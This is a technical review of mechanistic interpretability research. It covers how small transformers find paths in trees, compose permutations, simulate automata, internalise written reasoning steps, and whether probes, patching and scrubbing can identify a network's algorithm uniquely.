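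`6>13, 15>9, 0>2, 0>11, 7>6, 7>5, 1>15, 4>0, 8>12, 3>7, 3>1, 14>4, 14>8, 10>3, 10>14 | 9 : 10`

The path from the root, 10, to the goal, 9, runs through 3, 1 and 15. The first choice is between 3 and 14, and nothing near the root shows which is right.

In layer 1, the head copies the first node of each edge to the position of the second. The position of the 9 in `15>9` then holds both 15 and 9. In the same layer, the head at the last position of the prompt copies the goal there. Each later layer can then climb one edge:

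| Layer | What the head at the last position attends to | Node it adds there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goal | 9 |
| 2 | `15>9` | 15 |
| 3 | `1>15` | 1 |
| 4 | `3>1` | 3 |
| 5 | `10>3` | 10 |
| 6 | No further climb | None |

The climb has reached the root, and the node just below it, 3, is the answer. On the next pass, the network starts from 3 and has to find 1. The goal is now three edges away.

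Brinkmann and colleagues call a head that makes one of these climbs a deduction head. It works like an induction head in reverse. Given node B, it attends to the position that holds the edge from A to B and retrieves A.

Layer 1 has to assemble the edges, so at most five layers can climb. The number of layers doesn't explain how the network determines when to stop. In *Interpreting Planning in Transformers*, an earlier hackathon report on the same kind of network, Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues (2023) suggest that the MLP blocks detect when the search is complete. They based this on attention patterns and didn't test it.

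### Evidence for the climb

Linear probes support the claims about layer 1, as these F1 scores show:

| What the probe reads, and where | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole edge, at its second node | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| The whole edge, at its first node | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| The goal, at positions on the path | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The claim is only that the head copies a node from one position to another. A probe can sometimes compute a value that the network hasn't, but this probe can't do that before layer 1 because the copied node isn't in the vector yet. Causal masking keeps the first node's position from receiving the second node, so a high score in the middle row would have pointed to a mistake.

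The weights are consistent with the probe results. Brinkmann and colleagues multiplied out the weight matrices of the first head and found that the position of each edge's second node attended most to the position just before it, while positions after the goal attended to the goal. The same method showed that in layer 2 the goal matches edges that end in it. The intervening MLP blocks made the calculation intractable for later layers, so the evidence for those layers comes from scrubbing.

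The hypothesis for scrubbing is that the head in layer $\ell$ writes the node that is $\ell - 1$ edges above the goal. In the tree above, the layer-4 head should write node 3. The researchers can generate another tree that also has node 3 three edges above the goal but has different nodes elsewhere, and swap in the layer-4 head's output from that tree. If the head supplies only that node, the swap shouldn't affect the loss.

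For paths of up to five edges, the network recovered close to 100% of its performance, clearly better than the roughly 80% expected from guessing wherever there are two children to choose between. But many nodes have only one child. On the path from 10 to 9, only the first two steps involve a choice, so guessing randomly among the children would recover about 90% on average. Scoring only the steps with two possible children would have been a more stringent test.

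The test also seems milder than full causal scrubbing, since Brinkmann and colleagues describe swapping one head's output, while the full method replaces everything it can in a single run. Small errors from each head might then add up.

An interchange intervention could test the climb more directly by checking whether the network gives a new, predicted answer. In the tree above, suppose the researcher replaces the output of layer 2, which carries 15, with one that carries 12. Layer 3 should then find `8>12` and write 8, layer 4 should write 14, and layer 5 should reach the root, so the network should answer 14 instead of 3. This result would show that each layer looks up the parent of whatever node the previous layer supplied, using the edges in the current prompt. The scrubbing results fit this explanation, but they come only from swaps that should leave the answer unchanged.

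### Searches stored at unused positions

Five climbs aren't enough for some trees. In another tree that Brinkmann and colleagues show, the goal is 15 and the root is 12, whose children are 10 and 14. The path up from the goal runs through 13, 4, 7, 11, 5, 1, 8, 0 and 10 to the root. After five climbs the network has reached only 5, which isn't enough to determine which child to choose.

The heads in the first four layers still behaved as the hypothesis predicts on such long paths. But scrubbing the heads in layers 5 and 6 made the network confident in wrong answers, so those two heads must do something other than climb one edge at a time from the goal.

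Part of the explanation is that the network runs other searches at the same time. It runs them at positions whose content it doesn't need, such as commas, or first nodes that layer 1 has already copied elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. In layer 1, the network assigns each one a node from the tree, and the following layers climb from there as they do from the goal. The last layers then join the stored pieces to the main search.

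In the ten-edge tree, for example, the main search has climbed from 15 to 7 by layer 4. Suppose one unused position started at 7 and stored 11, 5 and 1, while another started at 1 and stored 8, 0 and 10. Layer 5 could add the first piece and layer 6 the second, bringing the search to 10, the right answer. The published attention pattern for this tree shows two unused positions climbing from different nodes, though not necessarily from 7 and 1.

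The extra searches begin before the goal appears in the prompt, so their starting points can't depend on it. Each position tends to start from a particular node, whatever the tree looks like. Position 36, for example, usually starts from node 6, but it starts from another node if 6 is a leaf or appears later in the prompt, where causal masking hides it. Whether the stored pieces cover the missing part of a path therefore depends partly on chance.

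A linear probe could read the stored pieces after layer 4 with an F1 of 92.8%. Brinkmann and colleagues based the probe's labels on which nodes each position had attended to. The result therefore confirms that the position received what the attention pattern suggested, but it isn't independent evidence of which search took place.

To test whether the network uses these pieces, they replaced the vectors at the unused positions after layer 4 with vectors from other trees. They measured the effect on the logit difference at steps with more than one possible child:

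| Edges to the goal | Effect of the replacement |
|---|---|
| Up to 4 | None |
| 5 | Minimal |
| 6 or more | Clear |

The short paths serve as a control. If foreign vectors simply disrupted the network, they should have disrupted it on short paths too. The change also occurs where the hypothesis predicts, at the point where the main search runs out of layers.

A probe couldn't have shown which trees the network needs the stored pieces for. The extra searches start before the goal appears in the input, so they should also run in trees where the goal turns out to be close. A probe would find stored pieces in those trees too, although the patching results show that the network doesn't need them.

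Storing searches this way lets the network compensate for its limited depth by searching in parallel. Five climbs from one position take five layers, but several positions can each make three climbs in the same three layers. The number of layers therefore limits the length of any one search more tightly than the length of the path the network can find.

### Ruling out leaves

Replacing the stored pieces didn't remove all of the network's ability to find long paths. Brinkmann and colleagues found that the network also raises the scores of the current node's children if they aren't leaves.

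This works because a path can't continue through a leaf. In the first tree, for example, the children of 7 are 6 and 5. If the network is at 7 and the goal is 13, the next step must be 6, because 5 is a leaf and isn't the goal. The rule identifies the correct child without any search whenever the other child is a leaf that isn't the goal. When both children have children of their own, as at the root of either tree above, the rule doesn't determine which one is correct.

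The rule helps most on long paths because the trees have only 16 nodes. A path of 13 edges uses 14 of them and leaves two for side branches, so a wrong turn often leads directly to a leaf. A network that relied on this rule would do worse on larger trees with longer side branches.

The heads in layers 5 and 6 carry out the rule in a roundabout way. They attend to every edge except those that start at the current node. Each edge they attend to lowers the score of its second node and raises the score of its first. The heads also lower the scores of nodes already on the path. If every edge counts equally, the scores at node 7 in the first tree change as follows:

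| Node | Lowered by its parent's edge | Raised by edges to its children | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, a child of 7 with one child | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 5, a child of 7 and a leaf | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15, elsewhere, with one child | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 12, elsewhere and a leaf | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0, elsewhere, with two children | −1 | +2 | +1 |

The heads don't attend to `7>6` or `7>5`, so nothing lowers the scores of 6 and 5. Brinkmann and colleagues say the effects roughly cancel for nodes elsewhere in the tree. That is true of nodes with one child, but a node with two children, such as 0, would get the same score as the right answer. Either the edges don't count equally or something else lowers the scores of such nodes.

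Probes at the last position show when this information arrives. Their F1 score for identifying the current node's children was 0 after layer 4, 48% after layer 5 and 98% after layer 6. For identifying whether those children were leaves, the scores were 0, 50% and 96%. These results fit the claim that the last two layers apply the rule, but the study has no patching test that isolates the rule. The evidence that the rule affects the answer comes from the weights, which show how the two heads directly change the model's output scores.

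### How complete the account is

The network combines a step-by-step search, further searches in parallel and a rule about leaves, which Brinkmann and colleagues describe as a fallback for problems the searches can't solve. But several of these methods may add to the same node's score on any given tree, and they don't measure how much each method contributes to the 99.7% accuracy.

The account is weakest for the last two layers on long paths. To show that the additional methods explain the failed scrubbing test, the researchers repeated it without replacing what the heads in layers 5 and 6 took from the edges' second nodes and from the unused positions. The network then recovered most of its performance at every path length. This confirms that the information missing from the climbing hypothesis passes through those connections. But exempting them makes the hypothesis less specific and the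 test easier to pass. A stricter test would swap in stored pieces from other trees that share the relevant part of the path, and check that the answer stays the same.

The analysis also covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although the network trained on shuffled lists. Sheshadri and colleagues explain why the order matters. If `7>14` comes before `14>10`, the position of the 10 can attend to the first edge and record that 7 is two steps above it. Later layers can extend this to nodes higher in the tree, still working at the edge positions. When the lowest edges come first, causal masking hides the edge each position would need, because that edge always comes later, but the network still finds the path.

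So the chosen order removes one of the network's methods and makes the others easier to see. The network may rely on this extra climbing on a typical shuffled prompt, but the study doesn't measure how much. Brinkmann and colleagues report that preliminary observations on other orders showed similar mechanisms with small variations, such as different unused positions.

The format also made the task easier. Each node had two tokens, one for when it came first in an edge and one for when it came second. A deduction head has to find the edge that ends in 15 and ignore any edge that starts there, and the separate tokens already distinguish the two. If 15 had only one token, the network would first have to work out its role from its position, which might take part of a layer and leave less depth for climbing.

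Finally, the network had only one task, so training could devote every layer to it. In a model with other tasks, climbing would have to share each layer with them. Even with a single task, a network of similar depth can learn a different algorithm. Saparov and colleagues studied a six-layer graph-search network without causal masking and found that it builds, for each node, the set of nodes reachable from it. Each layer merges these sets, so the distance covered can double from one layer to the next.

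## Telling step-by-step from parallel computation

One network can find a path by climbing a tree one edge per layer, while another can find the same path by merging larger and larger sets of nodes. A researcher who tests for only one method may find evidence of it in either network, because different methods can share some intermediate results. It is safer to list several methods first and work out what probing and patching should show under each. Li and colleagues did this for permutation composition, where a network tracks a row of objects through a series of rearrangements.

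### One product, worked two ways

Suppose eight moves, written as codes for the new positions, rearrange five objects. Working from left to right gives a new state after every move:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | 21345 | 13245 | 12354 | 23451 | 12435 | 21345 | 15342 | 32145 |
| State | 21345 | 31245 | 31254 | 42315 | 32415 | 31425 | 31452 | 13452 |

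The first state is just the first move, so this takes seven steps, and each step needs the result of the one before.

The moves have to stay in order, but it doesn't matter how one groups them. One can therefore also combine neighbours in pairs:

| Round | Combined moves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31245 (moves 1–2), 23415 (3–4), 21435 (5–6), 35142 (7–8) |
| 2 | 42315 (moves 1–4), 53412 (5–8) |
| 3 | 13452 (moves 1–8) |

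This also takes seven combinations, but the serial depth is only three, because combinations within a round can happen at the same time. Two of the partial products, 31245 and 42315, are also states in the first table. The other four never describe the row. One of these, 23415, is the combined effect of moves 3 and 4 on any row.

*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off theoretically. It constructs a recurrent network that combines $k$ elements in $k$ steps and a multilayer network that needs about $\log_2 k$ layers. The two-layer networks it analyses combine all $k$ elements at once, which requires a width on the order of $2^k$.

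### What each method predicts

Li and colleagues considered four methods for a network that has to give the state after every move.

The sequential method adds one move per layer. After layer 3, the first four positions hold finished states, and the later positions still hold only their own moves.

In the pairwise method, which they call the associative algorithm, each position combines its own product with the product of the moves just before it. If $h_{t,\ell}$ is the product at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, then

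$$h_{t,\ell} = h_{t-2^{\ell-1},\,\ell-1}\; h_{t,\,\ell-1}.$$

Position 8 holds the product of moves 7 and 8 after layer 1, of moves 5 to 8 after layer 2, and of all eight after layer 3.

A constant-depth method, such as counting reversals and signed shifts for three objects, finishes every position after the same few layers, however long the sequence is.

The parity-plus-pairwise method first counts swaps to find whether the state at each position is even or odd. It then works out the rest of the state by combining moves in pairs. In the example, seven moves are single swaps and 23451 is equivalent to four swaps, so the total is 11 and the final state is odd.

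A probe should be able to distinguish these methods. With 16 positions, a probe at layer 3 should decode about 3/16 of the states if the network works sequentially (4/16 counting the first state, which needs no computation) and 8/16 if it works in pairs. By layer 4, the sequential network has computed only one more state, while the pairwise network has computed all 16.

Prefix patching tests the same difference causally. The researcher takes a clean sequence and a corrupted one that differs only in its first move, then runs the network on the corrupted sequence. At a chosen layer, they restore the clean activations at the first position, then at the first two, and so on, and measure how far the logit difference moves back towards the clean answer. If the first move's effect on the answer runs through position 8 by that layer, restoring only the first seven positions doesn't move the logit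 difference back.

| Method | States a probe can read after layer $\ell$ | Positions to restore after layer $\ell$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | About $\ell$ | $\ell+1$ |
| Pairwise | $2^\ell$ | $2^\ell$ |
| Constant-depth | All of them, after a fixed number of layers | All of them, after the same layers |
| Parity plus pairwise | $2^\ell$, but the parity of every state after a few layers | $2^\ell$ if the two answers have the same parity, otherwise all |

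On a plot of layer against position, the boundary between prefixes that restore the answer and prefixes that don't is a straight line for the sequential method and an exponential curve for the pairwise method. The parity-plus-pairwise method adds a middle region. If the clean and corrupted answers differ in parity, restoring $2^\ell$ positions recovers everything about the clean answer except its parity, because the last position has already counted the corrupted move.

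### What the trained networks did

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model, on sequences of 100 moves with either three or five objects. The training targets included the state after every move. They also trained Pythia and GPT-2 models of several sizes, some pretrained and some starting from random weights.

Some networks matched the predictions for the pairwise method, and the rest matched those for parity plus pairwise. In both groups, the share of states that a probe could read rose roughly exponentially with depth. Probing and patching always agreed on which group a network belonged to.

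Attention patterns supported the division. The parity group had heads that attended mainly to odd moves. In the three-object network that Li and colleagues analysed, one head did so at 90% of the sequence lengths they checked, whereas no head in the comparable pairwise network did so at more than about 3%. A probe could read parity in the early layers of the parity group, but only at the last layer or not at all in the pairwise group.

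No network showed the sequential pattern. With 100 moves this was nearly inevitable, since combining one move per layer would take 99 layers, while repeatedly combining pairs takes seven. But a 12-layer network could have worked through the first dozen moves sequentially, and the probes found no sign of that either. This is more surprising because the networks were trained to predict every running state but no partial products such as 23415.

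The networks didn't use a full constant-depth method either, even for three objects, where such a method exists. The parity group used only part of that method, which was the count of reversals.

Li and colleagues caution that a network that uses a method must show its signatures, but another method might produce them too. They probed for states and parities, but probing for products of moves in the middle of a sequence would have tested pairing more directly.

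The method also affected performance on long sequences. Both groups were accurate up to about the training length and then failed abruptly, but the pairwise networks generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. In the pairwise networks, parity and the full answer failed at the same length, while in the parity group, parity stayed correct at lengths where the full answer had already failed.

### Why one network pairs and another counts first

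Two runs that differed only in the order of the training data could learn different methods. GPT-2 models learned the pairwise method about as often as parity plus pairwise, whether or not they were pretrained. Pythia models tended to learn the pairwise method if they were pretrained and parity plus pairwise if they started from random weights. Model size had little effect on which method a model learned.

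The difference appeared early in training. Networks in the parity group learned to get the parity right over all 100 positions before they learned the states, while networks in the pairwise group improved at both together.

Li and colleagues could also influence which method a network learned. When they first trained networks to report only whether the final state was even or odd, the networks went on to learn the parity plus pairwise method. This worked even on pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tended to learn the pairwise method.

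To steer networks toward the pairwise method, the researchers first trained them to predict the next token in documents made of three-object permutations, with some permutations more common in one document than in another. Networks that started from random weights then always learned the pairwise method. Predicting random permutations had no such effect, so the extra training alone wasn't the cause, but it isn't clear what was. Starting with short sequences and lengthening them didn't help, as two of five GPT-2 runs learned the pairwise method and three learned parity plus pairwise.

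An account of one trained network may therefore be wrong about another, even if both have the same design and accuracy.

### What partial answers reveal

A network's mistakes can also help distinguish the methods. Suppose a network tracks only object 1. If it works from left to right, it doesn't need to know where the other objects are. After four moves object 1 is in place 4, and the fifth move takes whatever is in place 4 to place 3.

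A pairwise method needs more information. The first four moves take object 1 to place 4, so the network has to compute where the last four take an object from place 4. It isn't enough to compute that they take an object from place 1 to place 5. Parity doesn't have this problem, because the parities of the two halves determine the parity of the whole.

In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) proved which partial summaries a network can combine in pairs and which it can only update move by move. In group theory, the first kind corresponds to normal subgroups and the second to any subgroup. They then examined what networks still got right when the networks couldn't identify the exact state.

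The standard transformers surveyed kept only summaries that can be paired. On even permutations of four objects, one transformer assigned 99.96% of the states to the correct one of three classes but identified the exact state only 24.98% of the time. Each class contains four states, so the transformer was guessing within the class.

Recurrent networks, which update a stored state after every token, went through stages that aren't possible with pairing. All six recurrent networks that learned the task with even rearrangements of five objects went through a stage of tracking the places of only two objects. The other three objects still had three possible arrangements, so accuracy stayed near 1/3 during that stage.

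This contrast fits with transformers not updating a state move by move, but it doesn't show that they were pairing moves. On sequences too long for the transformers to track exactly, shuffling the moves barely changed their predictions, so they were probably counting the moves and ignoring their order.

### Shallow solutions for other machines

Pairing works for automata in general, not just permutations. An automaton has a finite number of states and a rule, $q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$, that gives the next state from the current state and the next input. Each input therefore defines a table that lists the next state for every current state, and two tables combine into one, just as two moves do.

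*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that a transformer can simulate any automaton with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough. The construction for these automata uses counters and memory cells that later inputs can overwrite.

Some automata need even fewer layers. Two are enough to track a walker that moves left and right along a line of cells with a wall at each end. The walker's position depends only on which wall it touched last and on its moves since then, so a network can find that wall and count from there.

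Networks can also learn shallow solutions. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. With enough layers, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on every automaton, though training was unstable and some runs got worse as training continued. In a network trained on the walker task, some heads attended to the moments when the walker was at a wall, which is consistent with the construction.

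They call these solutions shortcuts because they use far fewer layers than there are inputs. In theory, the solutions are right for every input, but the trained networks got some inputs wrong. Suppose the task is to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. In 100 random bits, the number of 1s is usually between 40 and 60. A network that counts the 1s and has learned which of those totals are odd may fail when the total is 80.

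Accuracy fell when the share of 1s moved away from one half and when sequences were longer. Recurrent networks stayed accurate in both cases, as did transformers that wrote out each state and favoured recent tokens.

### Removing the written steps

A network that first learns to write out every step might carry out the same steps in its layers once it stops writing them. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sums of 15, 20 or 25 numbers modulo $n$, and with permutations of three objects. They first trained transformers to write every running total, then removed the totals one at a time, starting with the earliest, until only the answer was left. They ran each setting 30 times and counted a run as successful if its accuracy exceeded 95%.

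Four-layer networks failed when they trained only on the final answer. The same kind of network often succeeded when training started with the written steps and gradually removed them, and some networks succeeded with only one layer. A four-layer network can't add 25 numbers by adding one per layer, so these networks must have replaced the written procedure with a shallower one.

Networks with 4 layers succeeded more often than networks with 10 or 25 layers and about the same number of parameters. Tsilivis and colleagues conclude that the steps are spread across the network's width rather than its layers. But their wider networks often also had more attention heads per layer, and in a separate experiment extra heads improved success at the same width. Sums modulo $n$ also need little depth, because a network can add all the numbers at once and then take the remainder, so the result may not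 carry over to permutations of five objects.

The fewer steps the networks wrote out, the less reliable they were on unusual inputs. In arithmetic modulo 4, for example, 25 random numbers from 0 to 3 nearly always add up to less than 55, but the average total was 60 in the shifted test, which favoured larger numbers. A network that writes each running total only adds two numbers below 4 at a time, so the shift requires no new sums, whereas a network that adds everything at once has to handle totals it has hardly seen. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, and it matches the failures that Liu and colleagues found.

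Networks failed more often on sums modulo a prime $n$ (11 or 13) than on sums modulo 14, 15 or 16. Tsilivis and colleagues point out that a remainder modulo 14 follows from the remainders modulo 2 and 7, and they prove that a transformer can use this to compute the sum with less width. They conjecture that this makes such sums easier to learn. But their theorem gives no reduction in width for 16, which is a power of 2, and sums modulo 16 were still easier than sums modulo 13.

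### Parity by counting and by tree

Networks can use very different internal steps to solve the same task. Suppose a network sees a string of bits and has to report whether a secret subset of them contains an odd number of 1s. This is hard to learn from the answers alone, because finding only some of the secret bits doesn't make the network's answers more accurate. Training it on written intermediate steps helps by rewarding partial progress.

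Tsilivis and colleagues proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn the task with written steps and then solve it without them. The steps are the parities of the first secret bit, the first two, the first three and so on. Each time a step is removed from the training data, the network's attention extends to one more secret bit. By the end of training, the attention adds up all the secret bits, and a fixed MLP determines whether the total is odd or even. If the secret bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the written steps are 1, 1, 0 and 1, while the network computes a total of 3.

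Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, arranged the steps as a tree. They trained a four-layer transformer to compute the parity of 16 secret bits among 30. The written steps gave the parities of eight pairs of secret bits, then of four groups of four, then of two groups of eight, and finally the answer. Training hid these steps one level at a time. The network reached 100% accuracy in a single forward pass, and each layer attended to the two values it had to combine at its level of the tree.

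These layers do follow the partial results, but Huang and colleagues built the tree into the network. They set gates so that each layer could write new results only at the positions for its own level, and an attention mask let those positions attend only to lower levels. They also kept the positions of the removed steps as blank padding, which gave the network a place to store each result. The network only had to learn which two values to combine. The experiment shows that a network can learn the tree under these conditions, but it doesn't show that an ordinary transformer would learn it without them.

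A probe for the parity of two secret bits should succeed on the tree network but could fail on the counting network, even though both networks give the right answer.

### Steps that nobody wrote

In multiplication, too, a network can learn to do without the written steps it was first trained on. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers, gradually removing the written steps from its training. The network reached 100% accuracy, while one trained only on answers stayed below 1%.

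For 12×34, the written steps would be 48, 360 and their sum, 408. The trained network works digit by digit instead. Heads in layer 1 each attend to one digit from each number and store the result at various positions in the sequence. Layer 2 then collects the pairs it needs for each digit of the answer. For the tens digit of 408, the pairs are (1, 4) and (2, 3), whose products add up to 10, a number that never appears in the written steps.

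Bai and colleagues say that layer 1 stores the products of the digits. But their analysis of the attention heads shows a blend of the two digits' vectors, which identifies the pair without being its product, so the multiplication may happen in a later block. A probe in layer 2 estimated the sum for each digit, including the carry, with much less error than a probe in the network that had failed to learn the task.

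Some models don't seem to build up a state in order. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave pretrained language models texts in which someone puts objects into boxes, moves them and takes them out. If the layers handled these operations in order, a probe at the last token should be able to read a box's earlier contents in earlier layers. The probe couldn't do this in CodeLlama-13B, which instead seemed to gather the relevant objects at the last token all at once. Because the text names each object, the model can retrieve it without updating the contents of the box. Permutation tasks don't allow this kind of retrieval.

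An intermediate result in a multi-step computation can be a running state, the combined effect of moves 3 and 4, or a total that the network then reduces to odd or even. A failed search for running states therefore rules out at most the sequential method, and only in the places the researcher searched. To look for other methods, a researcher has to work out the intermediate results each would produce and fit probes for those values, such as 23415.

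## How far the evidence singles out one algorithm

Suppose probes find the intermediate results that a proposed algorithm would compute, patches change the network's answer in the way that algorithm implies, and scrubbing leaves performance intact. A different algorithm might have passed the same tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data fit only one value of it, and one can similarly ask how many algorithms fit the evidence about a network.

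### One task, several circuits

We can infer little from the task alone about which circuit a network has learned. In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, Muşat (2024) trained three transformers to follow chains of three links, as in `a=3,b=a,c=b,c=?`, with random vectors in place of letters. Each had 12 layers with one attention head per layer, and all three solved the task with very small errors.

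Muşat then studied the three networks' attention and removed heads to find out which ones mattered. In all three, the first useful head joined the two halves of each pair, as in an induction head. The rest of the circuits differed greatly. Each network also used four heads where three would have been enough, so a researcher who assumed the solution with the fewest heads would have been wrong about all of them.

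The networks solved the task in different ways even though they were trained to produce the intermediate results. Their training targets included every node on the chain because networks trained on the last node alone never learned the task. Three networks are a small sample, but the permutation networks also varied between runs.

Bracket matching leaves even more freedom in the choice of algorithm. In Sharma and colleagues' two-layer transformers, the second layer attended to the latest bracket that was still open, as one would expect. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that it doesn't have to. Suppose the first layer gives each bracket a vector for its type and nesting depth, and the second layer adds these vectors together with equal attention to each. If the vectors of matching brackets cancel out, the sum for `([]{` contains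 only the vectors for `(` at depth 1 and `{` at depth 2. From this sum, the MLP block can compute that the next closing bracket must be `}`. The network's attention pattern would show no sign of nesting.

For transformers whose first layer passes on only type and depth, Wen and colleagues derived a condition that perfect prediction at every length requires, apart from some technical assumptions:

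$$(e_{\text{open}} - e_{\text{close}})^\top W_K^\top W_Q\,(e - e') = 0.$$

Here $e_{\text{open}}$ and $e_{\text{close}}$ are the first-layer vectors of a matching pair, and $e$ and $e'$ are those of any two closing brackets the head might attend from. The condition means that the gap between the pair's attention scores is the same whichever closing bracket the head attends from, which lets the pair's contributions cancel in every case. The proof relies on completed pairs never affecting which brackets may follow. If each pair left a small remainder, enough pairs would outweigh the brackets that do affect what may follow.

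Many attention patterns meet this condition, and the trained networks had many of them. Networks with at least 97% accuracy typically didn't have the expected pattern. The condition, which relates several parts of the network, predicted behaviour that the appearance of one attention map didn't. Networks that came closer to meeting it did better on new strings, and rewarding it during training improved performance on longer ones.

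Sharma and colleagues report that near-total attention to the matching bracket was stable across random seeds, which seems to conflict with these results. The size of the MLP blocks may explain the difference. Wen and colleagues' construction uses an MLP whose width grows with the squares of the number of bracket types and the maximum depth. With 20 types and a depth of 10, the product of those squares is 40,000, while Sharma and colleagues' networks had at most 256 hidden units per block. With such small blocks, the networks may have had to use attention to find the right bracket.

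### Counting the accounts of one network

A network with fixed weights can have many explanations of how it computes its output. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted these explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. The networks had only fully connected layers, without attention, and learned simple logic gates such as XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

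In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, was tested with the rest of the network removed, and 85 still computed XOR perfectly. There were on average 536 consistent ways to read the neurons in each of these 85 circuits as logic gates, or more than 45,000 in total.

The other search started from the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues took two formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that matched the formulas' variables perfectly under interchange interventions. They found 159 matches, some for each formula.

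The readings are so numerous partly because a neuron's activation varies continuously, while a gate is either 0 or 1, so the reader has to choose a cut-off. One neuron in another XOR network worked like this:

| Inputs | Activation | Cut-off at −0.003 | Cut-off at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| One of each | Between the two | 1 | 0 |
| Both 0 | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |

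The neuron computes "not both" with the lower cut-off and "neither" with the higher one. Both readings are consistent with the rest of the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of this circuit, and many of them barely differ. In one, a later neuron computes OR from two earlier neurons, and in another it copies the first of them. The two gates would give different outputs only if the first neuron were 0 and the second 1, which no input produces. If readings count as the same whenever each neuron switches on for the same inputs, the 24 reduce to six. In all six, the first hidden layer separates "both" from "neither" and later neurons combine the two, but the readings differ in which neuron does what.

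A researcher who wants to know whether a network computes in steps may therefore not need to identify its exact algorithm. It's enough if every algorithm consistent with the test results includes those steps.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one reading. Training a network on several gates at once lowered these counts, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

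Swap tests on XOR offer few chances to expose a wrong account, though, because XOR has only four possible inputs. That leaves 16 ordered pairs to swap between, compared with a million for a sum of three digits. Even so, 52 of the 56 formulas that Méloux and colleagues tried on the network with the neuron above failed the swap test. Their results show that more than one account can pass these tests, but not how many would pass on a harder task.

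### Interventions that separate the accounts

Some of the same researchers explain one source of the problem with a much smaller example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). A network receives X, which is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. If everything outside the circuit is set to 0, a circuit with only A gives the right output, and so does a circuit with only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between them, because they are the same size.

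Forcing a component to 1 when X is 0 separates them:

| Account | Predicted output with A forced to 1 | Predicted output with B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | 1 | 0 |
| Only B matters | 0 | 1 |
| Both matter | 1 | 1 |
| Actual network | 1 | 1 |

If at least one account predicts every result correctly, more tests can only rule accounts out. This is a good reason to test both patches that should change the answer and patches that shouldn't, on many kinds of input. The right intervention is obvious in this example, but a large network may use its second pathway only on some inputs, and the researcher doesn't know in advance which ones. When several accounts remain, the researchers recommend reporting all of them.

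Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an account predicts and controls the network's behaviour. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions. This view works for someone who only wants to steer a model, but it works less well for finding out whether the model computed an intermediate result, because accounts that predict equally well can differ on whether it did.

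### When the map does the computing

To compare a network with an algorithm, researchers need a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, and they often train this map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, almost any network that solves a task matches almost any algorithm for it.

Suppose a network solves `a=3+4,b=a+5,b=?` and a researcher tests the false hypothesis that it first adds 4 and 5 to get 9. The map converts the activations of layer 1 into a new set of numbers, some of which are meant to represent the 9. Because different problems produce different activations, the map can work like a lookup table and match this problem's activations to 9, even if the network never adds 4 and 5.

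To test the hypothesis, the researcher replaces the 9 with an 11, taken from a problem in which the last number is 7. The network should now answer 14. But the original problem never produces an 11 in an ordinary run, so the map can translate the altered set of numbers back into any activations that make the later layers answer 14. The network then passes the test even though the map did the arithmetic.

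The proof rests on five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, which is always true of text. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer. Sutter and colleagues proved that, ignoring rounding, this is almost certain for a transformer with random starting weights. Every answer must be reachable from some set of activations in each layer. The network must be large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, and it must solve the task.

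The proof shows only that such a map exists. To see whether one can be learned, Sutter and colleagues compared linear maps with flexible non-linear ones. In one task, Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters had to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm had a single variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. The two smallest models didn't learn the task even when fully trained. With non-linear maps, models of all sizes matched the algorithm perfectly before training, when their weights were random. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a trained model.

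These tests used the same names the map was trained on. With new names, Sutter and colleagues could no longer match the untrained model to the algorithm. The trained 410-million-parameter model still matched perfectly with a non-linear map and fairly well with a linear one. Testing a map on items that weren't in its training data can therefore expose a false match.

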